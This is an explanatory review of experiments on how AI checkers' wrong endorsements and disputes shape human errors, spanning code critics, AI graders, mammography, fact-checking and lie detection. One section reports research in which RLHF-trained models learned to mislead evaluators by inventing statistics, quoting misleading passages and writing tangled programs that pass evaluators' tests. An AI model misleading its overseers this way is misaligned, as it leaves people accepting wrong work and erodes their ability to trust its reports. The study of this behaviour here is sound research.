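Before the changes, one model judged every kind of failure, using different instructions for each. The share of cases it flagged ranged from 0.04 per cent for biased content to 54.71 per cent for shallow reasoning. Some instructions led to false alarms. For example, one rule flagged a response for sycophancy if it contained three or more phrases of excessive praise in a short span. In practice, this rule flagged warm feedback that also gave the student specific corrections.

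Changing the model can have just as large an effect. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of responses that passed fell from 97 to 11 per cent in a day. The team had to investigate to establish that the products had not become worse. Anyone who had learned from experience how seriously to take that evaluator's disputes would have had to relearn it.

### Some flags are much less reliable than others

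An average can also hide large differences between the kinds of objection that one checker raises. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve systems that write referee reports on scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The systems also reviewed unaltered copies, which showed how often they raised false objections.

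For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the flags on unaltered papers were false. But across the leading systems, 30 per cent of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67 per cent were false in machine learning papers. For general issues, such as a conflict between the methods and the results, 3 per cent of flags were false. An author who knows only the overall rate would therefore trust an objection to an equation far too much.

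The estimates for mathematics are rough. The researchers mostly relied on AI models and software to decide which flags were false, and they checked the mathematics flags with a component of Skepthical, which is their own reviewer and one of the twelve systems. Their human check covered only the detection of planted errors in one paper.

These reviewers miss many errors as well as raising false flags. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest share of false flags in astrophysics, at 1.0 per cent, but it missed 63 per cent of the planted errors. An author could safely take its objections seriously, but would be wrong to assume that anything it didn't flag is correct.

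Given the same short prompt and the same astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. A 978-line prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37.3 per cent and left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged. The long prompt helped Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, the most, raising its detection rate from 28.8 to 61.0 per cent with the same model and tools. With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote 21 longer Python scripts to check the papers, compared with none with the short prompt.

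Detection also varied by subject. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 18 per cent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics and 58 per cent in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature, and partly to the planted errors in that field being easier to spot without opening the cited paper.

The audit defines the false-positive rate as the share of a system's flags that are false, so the rate can rise even when the system raises fewer false flags. On machine-learning papers, the longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but it also reduced the total number of flags from 131 to 69, so the false-positive rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

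### Similar F1 scores, opposite leanings

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* gives counts of both errors for AI graders that decide whether a piece of work meets each criterion on a list. If the candidate is "this criterion is met", a grader makes a wrong endorsement when it passes an unmet criterion and a wrong dispute when it fails a met one. The paper compares the graders' verdicts with human verdicts on two sets of tasks, one from investment banking and one of personal errands such as managing a calendar. The table converts the paper's counts into rates.

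| Grader and model | Tasks | F1 | Unmet criteria endorsed | Met criteria disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | Banking | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | Banking | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | Personal | 0.842 | 2.5% | 50.2% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | Personal | 0.827 | 20.6% | 18.6% |

Switching the model behind Gandalf, the researchers' own grader, to GPT-6.1-Sol made no statistically clear difference to F1. But wrong endorsements fell from about 115 to 22 each time it graded the whole set, while wrong disputes rose from about 111 to 266. If a bank made the same switch because the F1 scores were similar, its staff could rely more on the grader's approval but would have to deal with many more unfounded objections.

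On the personal tasks, Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge both used Gemini 3 Flash and had similar F1 scores, but Archipelago disputed half of the criteria that the work had met. On the banking tasks, with the same model, it disputed only about 10 per cent of such criteria. This is probably because Archipelago reads a snapshot of the files an agent leaves behind, which works well for a spreadsheet but may not show whether the agent sent a message or booked an appointment. A grader that treats missing evidence as failure will then dispute correct work.

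F1 does not show these differences because it is calculated from the number of unmet criteria caught and the total number of errors, regardless of kind. It also depends on how common unmet criteria are. A grader that marked everything unmet would score 0.504 on the banking tasks and 0.747 on the personal ones, where more of the criteria are unmet. The two error rates do not depend on how common unmet criteria are, but they are less certain for the personal tasks, which contain only 396 criteria.

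### CriticGPT and AI code review

Researchers had already found a way to adjust this balance in an AI that reviews code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. OpenAI wanted it to help the people whose ratings of ChatGPT's answers are used to train the model.

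To make training examples for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew the bugs. A separate *reward model* learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that it would score highly.

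Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers controlled the balance by generating 28 samples for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

A larger bonus favours critiques with more comments, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. Setting the bonus is therefore much like choosing an operating point, except that it changes how many objections the critic raises rather than whether it endorses or disputes the whole program. The standard setting produced about four quoted passages per critique.

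The researchers then gave contractors critiques that CriticGPT had already filled in, which they could edit, delete or add to. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. They also wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working without AI. They deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own, so much of the human contribution probably came from filtering out bad objections. Writing a critique took a median of around 50 minutes, and a reviewer with only five minutes might let more of the invented bugs through.

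OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs, but does not give a rate. The main tests could not measure false rejects either, because both sets of programs contained known bugs. Rejecting a faulty program because of an invented bug is still the correct decision, but the same comment on a sound program could cause a false reject. Most of CriticGPT's training code also contained inserted bugs, so it had little training on sound programs.

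Trębacz and colleagues later tuned OpenAI's code reviewer to raise few false alarms, but it is hard to tell from developers' reactions how many it still raises. Even comments that led to code changes may have been false alarms, because a developer can rewrite correct code in response to a mistaken comment. Measuring false alarms properly would require checking the comments against the code, including those that developers acted on.

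## Accepting wrong outputs that the AI endorses

When an AI wrongly endorses an output, the person checking it may search less of the evidence, stop searching sooner, or read an ambiguous detail as a sign that the output is correct. All three can lead to a false accept, but they need different remedies. A rule that radiologists must look over the whole scan would help those who search too little, but not those who see a tumour's faint shadow and take it for normal tissue because the AI flagged nothing.

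### How people search after an endorsement

Eye tracking gives the most direct evidence about how readers search. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. Forty of the cases had cancer, and the AI missed 14 of them.

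If we treat "this scan is normal" as the output being checked, the readers' median false-accept rate on those 14 cancers rose from 29 to 61 per cent. The baseline comes from the same readers and the same scans, so the rise can't be explained by the AI having missed the harder cancers. The readers' eyes also came to rest slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Hall reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort.

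A 6 per cent drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain twice as many missed cancers, and the rate doesn't measure how much of the breast a reader covered. Gaze also changed only in cases where the AI was wrong, although readers couldn't know which those were. If the lack of a mark made them search less, they should have searched less on normal scans too. But the test had only six normal scans that the AI correctly left unmarked, so it could easily have missed this effect.

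Some of the extra false accepts may have occurred because the readers had become generally more willing to clear women by the second session, which was always the one with the AI. The AI raised a false alarm on 14 normal scans, yet the readers cleared more of these women with it (39 per cent) than without it (21 per cent).

Reading times would show more directly whether people stop early. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. But scans with many marks probably have more to look at, so the shorter times on unmarked scans are weak evidence that readers stopped too soon.

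*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. The researchers describe this as a more efficient search. But a cancer that the AI misses may lie in the areas radiologists now look at less.

None of these experiments tested whether an endorsement changes how people interpret what they see. Researchers could test this by showing people a single ambiguous detail, with or without an endorsement, and asking how strongly that detail suggests a fault. They would have to ask about the detail rather than the whole case, because an informative endorsement is itself evidence that the case is normal.

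### When the AI confirms a person's own mistake

In the shape-matching experiment by Kim and colleagues, students chose an answer before the AI endorsed or disputed it. They corrected wrong choices far less often when the AI wrongly endorsed them than when it disputed them because it mistook the shape for an unrelated object. They also decided faster after a wrong endorsement, taking an average of 3.3 seconds compared with 4.8.

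Students may have decided faster after an endorsement because they stopped checking once the AI agreed with them, or they may have taken longer after a dispute because it gave them a reason to look again. Kim and colleagues included no trials without an AI verdict, so their results can't separate these explanations. For the same reason, the gap in errors combines the harm done by a wrong endorsement with the help given by a correct dispute. Students were also somewhat more confident in the wrong choices that the AI later endorsed than in those it disputed (52 compared with 43 on a scale of 100), though that difference may be chance.

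After each trial, students saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Their trust fell by an average of 7.0 points when the AI endorsed a wrong choice, compared with 0.8 points when it mistook a wrong choice for an unrelated object. At work, people often get no such feedback. A pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug after a camera system has approved it may never find out, and would then have no reason to trust the system less.

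### Which wrong outputs people catch

The chance of a false accept also depends on what is wrong with the output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US crowd workers to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the value correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 the energy it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its value chain.) The researchers chose the values themselves and planted the errors.

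| Planted error | Workers who caught it | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 18% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | About 23% |
| Value that breaks the definition rules | 31% | 69% |

A worker can catch a wrong digit just by comparing the claim with the table, but to catch a value that breaks the rules, they have to understand what counts as, say, a company-wide total. Workers did worse than chance on the rule-breaking values, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

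Rushing alone does not seem to explain why the workers missed errors. They spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and their incorrect judgments took as long as their correct ones. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics, slower workers did accept fewer wrong values, but also rejected more correct ones.

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's values, so it can't show how many of these false accepts the AI caused. Someone who read the tables unaided might misapply the same definitions. The rate for each kind of error is also based on very few tables, however many people judged them.

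### Effort, first impressions and bonuses

Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task and measured the results on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. For one feature, they required half of the workers to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect. These workers marked fewer values incorrect, so they accepted more of the wrong values and rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other workers, but the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis.

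The extra typing therefore seems mainly to have made the workers more inclined to accept values, whether right or wrong, as the threshold rule predicts for people who count their own effort as a downside of rejecting. Where false accepts do most of the harm, this change would make results worse even though accuracy stayed the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group flags.

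The second feature was the AI's accuracy on the first three tables, where its values were either all right or all wrong. This did not meaningfully change how workers judged the other seven tables. Beck and colleagues take this result as a sign that workers assessed each value afresh. However, they describe no feedback between tables, so workers who missed the early errors would have had no reason to lose trust in the AI.

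A bonus had no meaningful effect either. The researchers paid £1.95 for the task and offered half of the workers an extra £0.75 if they ranked in the top 10% for accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or the target too hard to reach, to change how carefully people checked.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall, though they also rejected fewer correct values. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable attitudes, which suggests that an ordinary group of crowd workers would lean towards accepting.

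The sceptics' higher accuracy depends partly on what share of the values are wrong. Suppose sceptics reject 5 percentage points more of both the wrong and the correct values. Their accuracy rises by 0.7 points if four values in seven are wrong, but falls by 4.5 points if only one in twenty is. Their lower rate of false accepts is therefore more likely to carry over to other work than their higher accuracy. Beck and colleagues also measured these attitudes without changing them, so we don't know whether making someone more sceptical would have the same effect.

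### Experience and wrong suggestions on mammograms

Experience appears to give only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the AI, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

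| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the 12 cases where the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated an average of about two correctly, and very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly. All three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown this difference.

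The experiment did not test radiologists without AI advice, so these gaps do not measure how many errors the AI caused. A radiologist could also give a wrong rating without following the AI, by choosing a category that was neither correct nor the one the AI suggested.

The accuracy figures pool suggestions that were too low with suggestions that were too high. If the candidate is the AI's suggested category, adopting either kind is a false accept. If the candidate is "this scan is normal", a suggestion that is too low can lead to a false accept, and one that is too high can lead to a false reject. Dratsch and colleagues report one result only for cases where the suggested category was too high. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.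 The experiment is therefore better evidence that inexperienced radiologists adopt suggestions that are too high than that they miss cancers.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems a fair judgment of the mammography experiments. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had no baseline. Taib and colleagues included a proper one but tested fewer readers, only ten.

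### Crowd workers judging whether statements are true

Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, asked crowd workers to judge the truthfulness of statements with and without labels and explanations from a language model. Workers who saw the model's information tended to overestimate how true the statements were. If we treat each statement as an output to be checked, and judging it true as accepting it, this tendency makes false accepts more likely.

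The model's wrong labels also misled the workers. The resulting errors could include false rejects as well as false accepts, since a wrong label can mark a true statement as false or a false one as true. When workers made a mistake by relying on the model, they reported lower confidence in their answers. If this holds in other tasks, an organisation could catch some false accepts by having a second person check low-confidence acceptances.

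### Outputs that argue for themselves

A language model can make a wrong answer more convincing by arguing for it, even without a verdict from a separate AI checker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes models better at this. RLHF uses a reward model that predicts people's ratings, as in the training of CriticGPT. If people rate some wrong answers highly because they sound right, training could reward answers for sounding right more than for being correct.

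In the main task, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read all of it. Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments (the task-specific reward) and another with one built from general ratings of chatbot answers. In a separate programming task, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

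| Task and reward | False-accept rate before training | False-accept rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but people approved them more often. To compare false-accept rates, Wen and colleagues used only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two possible answers, so both versions gave the same wrong answer. The 24.1-point rise in the false-accept rate with the task-specific reward therefore reflects more convincing arguments rather than harder questions or more plausible answers.

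The evaluators also did not search less after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. In this experiment, false accepts rose because checking turned up fewer signs of error. The trained models contradicted themselves less often, invented statistics, and picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer.

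One pair of programs shows how evaluators' tests can miss errors. Before training, the model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the task's full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, its program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The trained model's wrong programs also tended to be more tangled, so the student evaluators had to rely more on tests and less on reading the code.

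The crowd workers in Xu and colleagues' study were less confident when the model had misled them, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators were not. After the model was trained, the evaluators more often marked its wrong answers to the questions as correct with full confidence. Sending only low-confidence acceptances to a second checker would miss those false accepts.

These figures do not measure the total harm the arguments do, because nobody judged the questions without an argument. The programming result is also less certain than the others. Nine of the ten students made more errors after training, but with so few people the average rise was barely statistically significant.

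### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised serious doubts about how Wen and colleagues trained their models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code and found that both reward models for the question-answering task scored arguments without seeing the passage. The reward models therefore could not check an answer against the text, and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

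The language model usually lacked the necessary information too. The training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as not containing enough to settle the question. When they ran the original code, the trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Training can teach a model little beyond how to defend a guess when the model lacks the information to find the right answer.

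Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward. With the original set-up, they saw the same pattern as Wen and colleagues, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made it argue before choosing an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

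They also removed the full passages again while keeping the newer model and the new answer format. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the information was missing again. This counts against Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern, since the model or the answer format must also have mattered.

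Their rerun did not include human evaluators, training on the programming task, or the task-specific reward behind the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The task-specific reward model has the same flaw, because it did not receive the passages either. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

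The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, since people checking answers often lack time to consult a long source. They added that common training software shortens long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

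The reply is only partly convincing. People in a hurry may check a source badly, but the evaluators in the experiment could open the passage and search it. The reward model could not do either, so invented evidence worked more easily on it than on them. The paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning this limitation.

The criticism weakens the claim about training more than it weakens the human results. The flaws in the code affect how the trained models came to write persuasive arguments, but people still accepted the same wrong answers more often when those arguments accompanied them. The experiment therefore remains good evidence that a persuasive output can raise false accepts even when people check as hard as before. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, or that it would raise false accepts by 24 points in a commercial model. Chandna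 and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Nobody measured how often people would accept wrong answers from the model trained on full passages. Even if they accepted 70.2 per cent of them, as in the original experiment with the general reward, they would accept about 20 wrong answers for every 100 answers the model gave, instead of about 35, because fewer of its answers would be wrong.

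## Rejecting correct outputs that the AI disputes

A dispute gives the person something to look for. If an AI reviewer claims that a program skips the last item in a list, the programmer can run it on three items and see whether the third one appears. If it does, the objection is wrong and the programmer can accept the program. But if the AI claims that the program might slow down under heavy use, a quick test can't rule that out, and the programmer may start to see an ordinary line of code as the cause and reject a correct program. The same can happen with the bugs that AI critics invent. People can also reject an output they believe is correct, because overruling the AI could get them into trouble.

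### True headlines that ChatGPT called false

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured false rejects of political news. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Within each group, a control arm saw only the headlines, a second arm saw ChatGPT 3.5's answer below every headline, a third could click to see that answer, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people.

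If the output being checked is the claim that a headline is true, ChatGPT wrongly disputed four of the 20 true headlines and was unsure about 13. It disputed 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Because it never endorsed a false headline, the experiment can't show what effect a wrong endorsement would have had.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly disputed was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw its answers than in the control group (95 per cent interval 6.89 to 18.67). This is a direct estimate of AI-induced false rejects, because the researchers assigned people at random and both groups judged the same headlines, but it depends on only four of them. Since those four made up a fifth of the true headlines, the wrong disputes lowered belief in true headlines overall by about 2.6 points. DeVerna and colleagues report no offsetting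 fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly disputed.

ChatGPT gave "unsure" answers about two false headlines, and these answers raised belief in those headlines by 9.12 points (interval 1.69 to 16.35). Unsure answers often said that the claim was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it. People may have taken this as weak evidence that the headline was true. That inference would have been sound for this model, because 13 of its 15 unsure answers were about true headlines, but participants could not have known this.

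Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who looked were 16.59 points less likely than those who didn't to believe true headlines that it wrongly disputed. But they were 29.35 points more likely to believe false headlines that it correctly disputed. These comparisons don't measure the effect of the answers, because people may have looked mainly at answers about headlines they already believed, then kept their opinion.

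### A newer model with web search

The ChatGPT arms of the experiment date from March 2023, and the model could not search for recent news. The closest later test, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used GPT-5.1 with live web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers gave the chatbots left-leaning or right-leaning sources and instructions, but these made little difference to how much people's trust changed.

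The chatbots correctly labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of true headlines, compared with ChatGPT's 15 per cent in 2023. When they called a true headline false, trust in it fell by an average of 0.96 points in the first experiment and 1.02 in the second. When they called a true headline true, trust in it rose by 0.93 and 1.09 points. Wrong verdicts on true headlines therefore lowered trust about as much as correct ones raised it, even though the chatbots cited sources and people could ask further questions. When the chatbots called false headlines true, trust in those headlines rose by 0.45 and 0.27 points in the two experiments.

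The newer model wrongly disputed fewer headlines, but people showed no sign of having become better at resisting wrong disputes. The comparison is rough because a drop in trust from 5 to 4 is not a rejection. The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without seeing a verdict. And people may have started with more trust in the headlines that the chatbots wrongly disputed, which would leave more room for their trust to fall.

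The verdict "Unverifiable" mostly had the opposite effect to ChatGPT's unsure answers. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 and 0.66 points in the two experiments, while trust in true ones fell by 0.63 in the first and rose by 0.19 in the second. People may take a failed web search as a sign that no reliable outlet has reported the story, whereas an unsure answer from the 2023 model showed only that the model lacked the information. Nobody has tested this explanation by showing people both kinds of answer about the same headlines.

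### False aneurysm findings

Specialists also make false rejects when the AI wrongly disputes a correct output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart, and each session included both kinds of reading.

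In ten of the scans, the AI put a false mark on a real structure that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a loop in an artery or a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. If the candidate is "there is no aneurysm here", the AI wrongly disputes it with each false mark. The table shows how the three readers in each group judged these ten findings. "Unremarkable" means the reader was certain there was no aneurysm.

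| Readers | "Unremarkable" without AI | "Unremarkable" with AI | Follow-up advised without AI | Follow-up advised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The fall from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent overstates the rise in false rejects, because a reader who moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still thinks there is no aneurysm. If only ratings of "likely" or "certainly" present count as false rejects, the inexperienced readers' rate rose from 19 to 34 per cent of patients without an aneurysm, which could be due to chance. But they advised follow-up scans for more than twice as many of the false findings, and the extra scan matters more to a patient than the reader's rating.

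The radiologists may have made some of these recommendations without changing their own reading. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

Following the AI's marks also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. But aneurysms are rare in ordinary practice. At the 2 per cent prevalence that Kim, Schramm and colleagues cite, about nine in ten patients flagged by a typical AI system would have no aneurysm.

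### Accusations of lying

People seem more reluctant to follow an AI when it accuses someone of lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. A fictitious AI rated each account from −50 (deceptive) to 50 (truthful), and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89 per cent accurate and others that it was 54 per cent accurate, and set its verdicts to match those figures.

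When the AI judged an account deceptive, participants rated it on average 19.4 points more truthful than the AI did, but when the AI judged an account truthful, they rated it only 5.3 points less truthful. The AI still influenced their ratings. Its own ratings averaged about 25 points from the midpoint, so participants' average ratings must have been about 6 points on the deceptive side when the AI judged an account deceptive and 20 points on the truthful side when it judged one truthful.

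Participants' ratings also differed more from the AI's when it made an accusation with more confidence. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations, but much of the pattern could come from the rating scale itself. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every account 10 would be 15 points away from an AI rating of −5 and 55 points away from −45.

The paper does not separate right accusations from wrong ones, so it is unclear how many false rejects people avoided by resisting the AI. Resistance did hurt their performance when the AI was good. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants who saw the 89 per cent accurate AI scored 0.76, while the AI alone scored 0.90.

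In an earlier experiment, reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one statement about someone's weekend plans. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that accusing a writer of lying could cost that person a bonus. A baseline group had no AI, a second group automatically saw the verdict of a real lie-detection model, and a third could buy the verdict for £0.05. A fourth group could ask to buy it but never received it.

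Unaided judges accused 19 per cent of authors. An unrequested AI verdict of "lie" roughly doubled the rate to 40 per cent, though most judges still overruled it. Among judges who had paid for the verdict, 85 per cent followed it when it was "lie". These judges chose to consult the AI, but they were probably not much more inclined to accuse people in general, since judges who asked for a verdict and didn't get one accused only 28 per cent of authors.

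The paper reports how many accusations were right. If we treat "this statement is true" as the output being checked, that is enough to calculate both the false accept and false reject rates.

| Arm | False-reject rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.7% | 84.3% |
| Verdict shown automatically | 23.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict available for purchase | 31.0% | 67.5% |
| AI alone | 47.1% | 19.2% |

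The automatic verdicts greatly reduced false accepts but barely changed the total of false rejects, even though the AI wrongly disputed 120 of the 255 true statements in that arm. Judges rejected 61 true statements in all. They rejected only 24 statements, rightly or wrongly, after a verdict of "truth", so at least 37 of the 61 false rejects followed a wrong dispute. Judges therefore rejected at least 31 per cent of the wrongly disputed statements, compared with the 22.7 per cent of true statements that unaided judges rejected. The wrong disputes probably caused some false rejects, and correct endorsements probably prevented a similar number.

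### Second readers in breast screening

Radiologists can also judge an AI's findings more harshly than a colleague's. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this process using cases from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. An AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and marked suspicious areas. One of four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomly varied who read first and whether they told the second reader who it was.

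When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.1 times as high if the first reading came from the AI (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 3.15). They attribute this mainly to second readers removing the AI's false marks. If the output being checked is "this breast is normal", those marks wrongly disputed it, and the readers who removed them were resisting wrong advice.

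This resistance did not offset the AI's larger number of false alarms. The AI alone flagged 28.5 per cent of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5 per cent for the radiologists. After the second reading, the false-reject rate was 20.5 per cent with the AI first and 16.4 per cent with a radiologist first. Across both kinds of first reader, second readers removed 193 of 394 false marks, so about half still led to a false reject. No second reader read the scans without a first opinion, so there is no unaided baseline.

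The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had correctly marked. Each dismissal was a false accept, made after the AI had correctly disputed the output. In six of the 13 cases, the second reader didn't know that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours may have been subtle, that the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small, or that its many false marks may have overloaded the readers.

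Knowing the source of the first reading made second readers more critical. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew the source, compared with 13.6 per cent when they didn't.

### Why people resist some wrong disputes

Expertise could explain why false marks influenced the inexperienced aneurysm readers but not the very experienced ones. But each group had only three readers, so the difference could come from a few individuals. Expertise also can't explain why people resisted accusations of lying, since unaided judges in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment were right only 46 per cent of the time. People may resist the AI's advice simply because they believe they are experts. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its ratings (a correlation of 0.34). But the researchers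 asked them for this comparison after the task, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

The results also fit the threshold rule, under which people need more evidence to reject an output when a false reject has worse consequences. Calling an honest person a liar harms someone, whereas doubting a true headline in a survey harms nobody. The aneurysm readers overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm (a false accept) was worse than raising a false alarm (a false reject), and some feared legal trouble if they ignored the AI. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments varied the consequences of rejecting an output. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, ChatGPT gave written answers about the headlines, while the lie detectors gave only a verdict or a rating.

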